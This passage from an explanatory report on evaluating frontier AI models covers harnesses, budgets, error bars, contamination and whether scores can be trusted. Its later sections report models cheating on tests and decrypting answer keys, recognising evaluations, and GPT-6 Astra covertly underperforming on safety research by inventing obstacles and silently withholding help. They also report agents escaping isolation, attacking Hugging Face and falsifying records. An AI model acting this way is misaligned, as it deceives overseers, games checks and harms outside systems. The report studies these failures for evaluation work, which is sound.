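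A stronger objection is that OpenAI itself defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and puzzles and mathematics problems measure very little of that work. AutomationBench comes closer to measuring it, and Astra still failed most of the workflows in that test. Astra also scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' general index (61.2 and 60.9), and Live Science reports that it scored lower than Sol on tests of customer support and scientific programming. Astra's reasoning scores are good evidence that it can quickly learn the rules of small, closed worlds, but they don't show that it is AGI under either definition.

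### Using a reasoning score in a release decision

A large rise in reasoning scores can be an early sign of general progress. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made a sudden advance on ARC-AGI-1 in late 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation credits the same reasoning ability for the coding agents that became widely useful over the following year, though it runs the test and made this judgment in hindsight. A developer that sees such a jump in an unfinished model still has good reason to start its slower, more expensive tests of cybersecurity, biology and AI research early.

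The score says much less about what those tests will find. OpenAI's table of September results gives these figures:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | GPQA Diamond | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 96.0% | 57.9% | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 93.7% | 55.8% | 30.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 93.7% | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 95.3% | 19.1% | – |

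Astra has the highest score of these models on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but the lowest on Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI ran Astra without its production safeguards, which may account for part of its lead on ExploitGym. Even so, a safety team that ranked these models by their exam results would have misjudged which one posed the greatest cyber risk. Gemini 3.8 Flash is within a point of Astra on GPQA Diamond but completes only a third as many terminal tasks.

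A low score on a general reasoning test doesn't rule out skill at attacking software either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 but 78.5% on ExploitBench, another test of writing attacks. With two harness settings changed, it scored 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Even the higher score would not have indicated how well the model could attack software.

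Most of these tests can no longer give an early sign, because the best models score at or near the maximum. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. Until harder tests are ready, a successor to GPT-6.2 Astra could be far more capable and still get the same 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

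## Choosing the tools, effort, budget and model version for a test run

The harness accounts for most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Testers usually choose the harness first because it determines what the model can remember and do. They then choose the reasoning effort, the budget, the number of attempts, whether the model has internet access, whether its safeguards are on, and which version of the model to test.

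### The harness

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after each move, although the model can carry notes forward. In July 2026 the harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A model could therefore lose the record of its early moves as well as its reasons for them.

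The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that a model's developer designed for it. For Astra, the harness keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. ARC Prize found that Astra used 49% fewer total tokens with the adapter on games it solved with both harnesses at the same effort level.

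The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models on the same interface. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra performs with OpenAI's own memory-management tools, and is more relevant to customers who will use those tools. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex.

OpenAI has a point, because identical settings don't guarantee equal conditions. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model trained to write everything down. But if companies can choose any harness, they can build knowledge of the test into it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize keeps game-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the harness's builders.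 The adapter is a reasonable compromise, since it manages memory but contains no strategy for the games. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately.

Many readers nevertheless saw Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. When both models use the Standard harness, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra scores 62.7%, which narrows the gap from about 92 points to about 55. With OpenAI's settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

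An unsuitable harness is often easier to spot in the transcripts than in the score. OpenAI noticed that Sol thought for a long time before each move but made little progress, because it had to work out the game again every turn. A more elaborate harness doesn't always help, though. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, used an agent that could delegate work to other agents and consult 476,000 mathematics papers, but neither feature had improved accuracy over a basic agent in an earlier benchmark of open conjectures. It makes sense to compare a few harnesses on practice tasks before paying for the full run.

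### Reasoning effort

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, since the 99.9% came from a lower setting than the 62.7%. ARC Prize published results for six levels:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
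| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the adapter. TNW points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The run at maximum effort was the cheapest with both harnesses, probably because a model that figures out a game sooner needs fewer moves, and each extra move costs money to process the history again. A buyer who chooses low effort to save money on a long task may therefore pay more.

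Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so chance may explain some of this.

A product comparison should use the effort level that customers will use and report the cost next to the score. A safety team should start at the highest level and check whether the score is still rising there. With the Standard harness, Astra gained 3.4 points between the two highest levels, so 62.7% may not have been its limit even with that harness.

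### Limits on tokens, time and money

FrontierMath Erdős shows how much a score can depend on the budget. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, selected them for their interest and difficulty. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

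Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, one for $218 and the other for $247, and the other four models solved none.

An accident in this run shows how other budgets would have changed the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs afterward and didn't count a third solution because it had cost $405. Astra would have solved no problems with a $200 limit, two with $300 and three with $500.

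The calculation is imperfect because Astra paced its work using a budget tool that misreported how much money it had left. When Astra had actually spent $300, the tool showed only about $160. It might have worked differently with the correct figure.

Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once:

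| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The successful ones cost only about $4,600, so roughly 98% of the money went on failed attempts. The five solutions leave Astra's score at 3%. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that they are not a benchmark score, because the budgets, agent settings and number of attempts varied between problems. The other four models also didn't get the same chance.

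A budget may be too small if many attempts end at the limit. All 66 of Astra's failures did, so they show only that it didn't solve those problems for $300. It may have found an argument and run out of money while writing it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's standard library lacked a result the proof relied on.

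Dollar limits are useful to buyers but make it harder to compare ability over time. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard token prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, according to IBTimes UK, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens. A later model could then score higher without being better at mathematics. A token limit avoids this problem.

The actual cost of a run is also worth checking. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in the table of effort levels cost more.

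### Number of attempts and internet access

If Epoch AI had tried problem 548 only once, it would probably have missed that Astra could solve it. The tester should set the number of attempts beforehand and use the same number for every task and model, to avoid retrying until the score looks good.

Benchmarks from the same organization can allow different tools and numbers of attempts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a separate set of open problems on which each model gets four runs, with up to a million output tokens per run and a web search tool. On FrontierMath Erdős, a model gets one attempt and no internet access.

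A model tested without internet access may fail because it can't look up a fact or manual that real users could find online, but a model with access may find the answers or leak the tasks. ARC Prize turns off web search to keep its unpublished games from leaking. Epoch AI provides an offline collection of mathematics papers, which is a good compromise, although the collection stops in 2022 and may lack a result the model needs.

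The case for keeping FrontierMath Erdős offline has become stronger since August. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model with a search tool could now look up some of the solutions. The transcript should show any such search, so testers should read the transcripts of successful attempts as well as failed ones.

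### Safeguards and model version

Developers add safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. A safety team should turn them off in a capability test, because an attacker may find a way around them. A customer can't turn them off, so a product test should leave them on.

A comparison has to make the test settings clear for every model. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", while Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI doesn't specify in that sentence whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If Astra had them, they could account for some of the improvement.

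Testing an early version of a model leaves more time to act on the results, but later training can change its abilities. Testing the version that customers will use gives the most relevant results, but that version may not be ready until shortly before release. A developer can test early and then repeat the most important tests on the final version. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the developer can no longer safely base the release decision on the early results.

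Models can also change after release. OpenAI warns in GPT-6 Astra's system card that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. Someone who sees different scores for the same model in an old card and the new one could mistake an update to the model, or a change in the test, for an error.

### The highest score or equal conditions

A company comparing two products wants to know which is better for its work, so it should test both on the same tasks, with the same limits and harnesses of similar quality. If one gets ten attempts and the other gets one, the result is weak evidence about the models.

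Someone determined to misuse a model, by contrast, will choose a harness that improves its performance and try more than once. A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if the team has tested the model with the better tools, higher effort and larger budgets that such a person might use.

Insufficient elicitation can reverse a verdict. Suppose a developer treated any ARC-AGI-3 score below 80% as evidence that a model lacked some dangerous ability, though none of the frameworks discussed earlier does this. At maximum effort, Astra would score below that threshold with the Standard harness and far above it with the adapter. A developer who used only the Standard harness would reach the wrong verdict because of how that harness manages memory.

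Adding a fixed safety margin wouldn't reliably solve this. The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 points, and OpenAI's similar settings raised Sol's by 25 on the public games, but nobody could have known either figure without trying the settings. Users may also find better settings after release and so get more out of the same model.

No team can try everything, so it should base the budget on what the attackers it is concerned about could spend. Few lone attackers could spend $220,000 on one goal, but a government could. A team can record what each success cost, as Epoch AI did, and calculate the score at several budgets from one run. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and the team shouldn't use it to rule out a capability.

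High scores need checking too, because a model may have cheated or found the answers. But a genuine success is evidence of ability even if the tester needed an unusual harness to get it.

### How much a score could vary by chance

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

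SE = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 90% on 43 tasks, the size of FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 43), or 4.6 points, and the interval is plus or minus 9 points. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points, and the interval is plus or minus 3.5 points.

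Larger benchmarks give more precise scores, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The difference between two models' scores is also less certain than either score. If two models score around 80% on separate samples of 500 tasks, the interval for the difference is about plus or minus 5 points. If both attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task usually gives a narrower interval, because some tasks are hard for both.

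The formula works poorly near 0% or 100%. For Astra's two solutions out of 68, it gives an interval from −1% to 7%. For the models that solved nothing, it gives a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. Yet a model with a 3% chance of solving each problem would score zero about one time in eight. The benchmark run alone is therefore weak evidence that Astra would beat the other models on a new set of Erdős problems. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the two problems Astra solved, since it solved both every time Epoch AI tried.

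The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one new insight might be enough to solve all seven. Related tasks usually make the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

Error bars on charts need a label that states which interval they show. Epoch AI shows one standard error above and below a FrontierMath Erdős score, whereas OpenAI gives 95% intervals for some of its safety tests, which would be about twice as wide for the same data. Neither interval includes the uncertainty that comes from the choice of settings. For example, more games would have made Astra's 62.7% more precise but would not have brought it closer to 98.6%.

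### What a report should state

The table lists the information readers need to interpret a score. The last column applies the list to the two jailbreak tests described in GPT-6 Astra's system card. In these tests, attackers try to get the model to help with something harmful. One test uses fixed prompts, and the other uses attackers that adapt over several turns.

| Setting | What to state | Jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card |
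|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version of every model, and whether it is the released one | Scores for older models may come from later versions |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, and how it handles memory | Attackers address the main model directly |
| Reasoning effort | Level for every model | Not in the written description |
| Limits | Tokens, time and money, and how many attempts reached a limit | Not in the written description |
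| Attempts | Number per task, and how they combine into a score | With adaptive attackers, the model must resist every attempt |
| Internet access | On or off, and any blocked sites | Not in the written description |
| Safeguards | On or off, for every model | Production safeguards off |
| Tasks and scoring | Version, number of tasks, any left out, and partial or full credit | Fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, and the score is the share of attacks refused |
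| Uncertainty | Standard error or interval, and which one | 95% intervals for the fixed prompts |
| Corrections | What changed, and when | Dated change log for the whole card |

The card handles safeguards and uncertainty well, and it discloses that OpenAI designed the fixed prompts to break earlier models, so those models' lower refusal rates are to be expected. Astra's lead over them on these prompts therefore probably overstates how much safer it is against new attacks. To test whether Astra's resistance carries over, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data.

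The missing reasoning effort setting matters more, because without it an outside tester who gets a different refusal rate can't tell whether the model or the test has changed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, and its resistance to attacks may also vary.

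## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Even a test with well-chosen and fully reported settings can give a misleading score. The model may have seen the answers, satisfied the grader without doing the task, recognized that it was being tested, or held back on purpose. To check for these problems, testers usually have to read the run transcripts as well as the scores.

### Contamination

Tasks and answers on the public web can end up in a model's training data, and a model that has learned an answer can reproduce it without the ability that the task requires. Suppose a model could solve a share *p* of the tasks unaided and knows the answers to a random share *c*. Its score is then

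*s* = *p* + *c* × (1 − *p*)

A model that could solve 70% of the tasks on its own and has learned the answers to 10% would score 73%, because the leaked answers help only with tasks it would otherwise fail. If it has learned half of the answers, it would score 85%. Testers can also reverse the formula to estimate *p*, but they seldom know *c*. OpenAI, for instance, showed that models had learned some SWE-bench Verified answers but didn't say how many.

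One check is to use tasks newer than the training data. Open research problems are ideal for this because nobody has an answer to leak. But OpenAI and others have published solutions to FrontierMath Erdős problems since August, and later models may train on them.

For ordinary tasks, testers can compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If a model scores 80% on the older tasks and 65% on the newer ones, leaked answers could explain the drop, but the newer tasks may also be harder. An older model whose training data predates both sets can help separate these explanations. If it scores 50% and 45%, greater difficulty accounts for roughly 5 of the 15 points, and the rest probably comes from leaks. This comparison misses new tasks that closely resemble old ones, such as puzzles in a format the developer has used for training.

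A developer can also check for leaked answers directly by searching its training data for the text of the tasks or for marker strings like the one in GPQA. A text search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders can't search the data, so they have to question the model, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models.

Neither check covers answers that the model finds during the test. BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about obscure facts on the web, is especially exposed to this problem because the model has to search the internet. Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, working as several agents, got its answer from benchmark material. Most involved ordinary leaks from sources such as papers and blog posts, according to *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*.

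Test runs can create new leaks. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* describes how some shopping sites turn every search query into a permanent web page. An agent's query may contain much of the test question, and another agent working on the same question can later find that page.

### Cheating

METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model obtained information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

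METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
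| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A simple success rate can also vary with how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester leaves those four attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This suits a buyer, who doesn't get a working program from a model that only fools the tests. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly had none been available. Counting cheating as success overestimates it, because the model gets credit for work it never did. Leaving out the runs with cheating left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval,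 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research. This conclusion is reasonable, but it was less independent than a successful measurement by METR would have been, because OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores.

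Where possible, it is better to remove the shortcut and run the task again. Anthropic did this for some of the BrowseComp scores in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, and Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Model and setup | Original score | Corrected score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked three answers wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Reran 11 problems with the leaks blocked, and eight were still correct |
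| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | Marked nine answers wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | Reran 11 problems with the leaks blocked, and five were still correct |

All four corrections are under one percentage point. The reruns suggest that marking every suspicious answer wrong is too harsh, since Opus 4.6 could answer 8 of the 11 questions without the leaked material. They also show that a model may use a leaked answer even when it doesn't need one.

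Multi-agent setups use more tokens and so have more chances to come across a leak. For Opus 4.6, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* reports an unintended-solution rate of 0.87% with several agents and 0.24% with one. Nine of the 11 multi-agent cases were plain leaks. In the other two, Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and obtained the answer key. One of these attempts took 40.5 million tokens. The benchmark's creators had encrypted the answers, but The Decoder reports that the model found what it needed to decrypt them in publicly accessible code.

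Testers search the transcripts for cheating, usually with the help of another model, and can miss some of it. In its first search, Anthropic missed the three single-agent answers by Opus 4.6 and the nine by Sonnet 4.6. It rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the scores for the other single-agent setups may still be slightly too high. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the same model may cheat more or less often in a different test.

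### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. This is a particular problem for alignment tests, because they measure what a model chooses to do. It can also affect capability scores if the model looks for the answer key, as Opus 4.6 did, or does less than it can.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another model read the tested model's written reasoning and flag passages that mention a test. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. Each model continued the same earlier conversation, and a language model simulated the tools' responses. Apollo Research separately looked for evaluation awareness in its own tests of deception and sabotage.

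| Setting | Model | Share of runs with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original work sessions | Several models | 0.76% |
| Apollo's tests, xhigh effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, xhigh effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

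The original sessions were real work, not tests, so the 0.76% must consist of mistaken suspicions by the models or false alarms by the monitor. Astra's much higher rate in the simulation suggests that it detected something artificial. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, but this doesn't show how large the increase was.

These rates may be too low because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Astra often writes short reasoning, or almost none. It also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than earlier models do. When OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The absence of written signs is therefore weaker evidence that Astra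 didn't recognize a test, though this doesn't prove that it hides any awareness.

Anthropic has more direct evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said it might be being tested in about 13% of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Researchers found patterns inside the model that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognizing tests influenced the model's behavior even when the model didn't mention them. With the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness of tests explained only part of its improvement.

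A simpler check is to drop the runs with written signs of awareness of being tested and see whether the result changes. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, so Astra had 53% fewer flags. When OpenAI kept only the tasks on which neither model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though awareness that the models didn't write down still could.

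To test how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI also showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of real and simulated runs and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this test a better guide to awareness than the comparison with the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. However, Astra may notice flaws in the simulation that Sol misses.

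Models that are aware of being tested don't always look better than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks the reason may be what the model believes the test is for. A model that takes an obstacle for part of a puzzle, for example, may treat getting around it as acceptable. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking models.

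Since the bias can go either way, testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognized its tests. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

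### Deliberate underperformance

A safety team that mistakes deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability may wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", Transformer reported.

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that Astra was covertly underperforming on safety research. Its researchers first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before the model's release, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra added unnecessary preconditions, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One researcher who used it to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

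Difficult projects or bad luck could have caused complaints like these, so OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The tasks in each pair differed only in the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation. One looked like AI safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. OpenAI then scored the model's work against criteria the model couldn't see.

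Astra met about 10% of the criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference, which makes it unlikely that the safety wording itself made the tasks harder. OpenAI then removed more and more runs to see what was behind Astra's gap:

| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
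| Also without runs whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The gap almost disappeared once OpenAI removed the runs with ethical doubt, so doubt and poor performance were clearly correlated. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor performance, because something else about those runs could have caused both, and removing so many runs may have left an unrepresentative sample.

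OpenAI found a similar pattern in its employees' everyday use of Codex:

| What the monitor found | Safety and alignment requests | Capabilities requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to withhold help without telling the user | 0.25% | 0.11% |
| Expression of ethical doubt | 7.9% | 2.9% |
| Explicit refusal | 1.63% | 0.56% |

Researchers disagreed about how alarming this was. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, saw it as an unexpected failure that showed how little developers understand their models. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marcus Williams of OpenAI thought the model probably found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse openly. When another OpenAI employee offered a similar defense, Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that an aligned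 model would tell the user it didn't want to help.

The evidence so far favors Williams's explanation. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, as one would expect from an overcautious model. OpenAI also found no sign in Astra's reasoning that the model was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research, but it couldn't rule out motives that the model didn't write down.

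The cause of the behavior is still uncertain. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training rated covert withholding higher than open refusal or full completion. OpenAI also suspected a dataset from an earlier stage of training. The gap disappeared when OpenAI subtracted that dataset's effect from the finished model, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone was responsible.

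An innocent motive would only partly reassure a safety team. Tests of dangerous capabilities involve weapons, attacks on software and other subjects that an overcautious model is likely to find objectionable. The model may then underperform most on the tests the team uses to rule out danger. One remedy is to also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to assist without refusing.

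To look for underperformance in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, as Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model had considered any of these.

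A review of 1,000 transcripts can find common problems but may miss rare ones. If 0.25% of transcripts contained a visible decision to withhold help, as in Astra's safety work, the chance of finding none would be about 8% (0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰). If only 250 of the transcripts came from the final version, the chance of finding none from that version would be 53%.

The main limitation, more than sample size, is Anthropic's assumption, as reported by Mowshowitz, that a model would be unlikely to underperform deliberately without ever mentioning it. Astra did sometimes mention it, but removing those runs narrowed OpenAI's gap only from 5 points to 4.7, so a review that relied on explicit statements would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to do so.

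Matched tasks are better at detecting silent underperformance because they measure the work itself. But they reveal it only when it depends on how the two versions differ, since a model that held back equally on both would show no gap.

### Harm during a test

Cheating can also harm people outside the test, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

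In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describe how the agents behaved. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

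The trouble often began with faulty tasks. ExploitGym unintentionally included flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way, since it is sometimes hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR therefore concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around.

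This account of the agents' motives is well supported but not certain. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, far too many to read in six days at OpenAI's offices, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. Agents had also falsified parts of the record, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

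Faulty tasks lowered scores in SWE-bench, but in ExploitGym they gave capable agents a reason to attack the test itself. Before a run, testers should use an expert or a reference solution to check that each task is possible, and let the agent report that it can't find a solution. They also need stronger isolation than in an ordinary product test, because turning off the model's safeguards removes one barrier to it attacking systems outside the test.

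## Combining scores into time horizons and capability indices

Even reliable scores are hard to turn into a trend, because models saturate most benchmarks within a few years and the replacements contain different tasks. Two methods put models from different years on one scale. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, and Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Safety teams use such scales to see whether AI progress is speeding up, which they must know to apply a threshold like Anthropic's doubling condition.

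### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and asks them to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours would give a length of two hours.

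METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that the people timed on its tasks start without any knowledge of the project. Someone who knew it well would probably be faster, so a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, reviews any runs that look like cheating, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

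*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *P* is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *P* is 80% on the same curve.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the whole curve. The longer task is 10.7 times the length of the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings. Over that distance the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so *β* = ln 4 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve then gives these chances:

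| Length of task for a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

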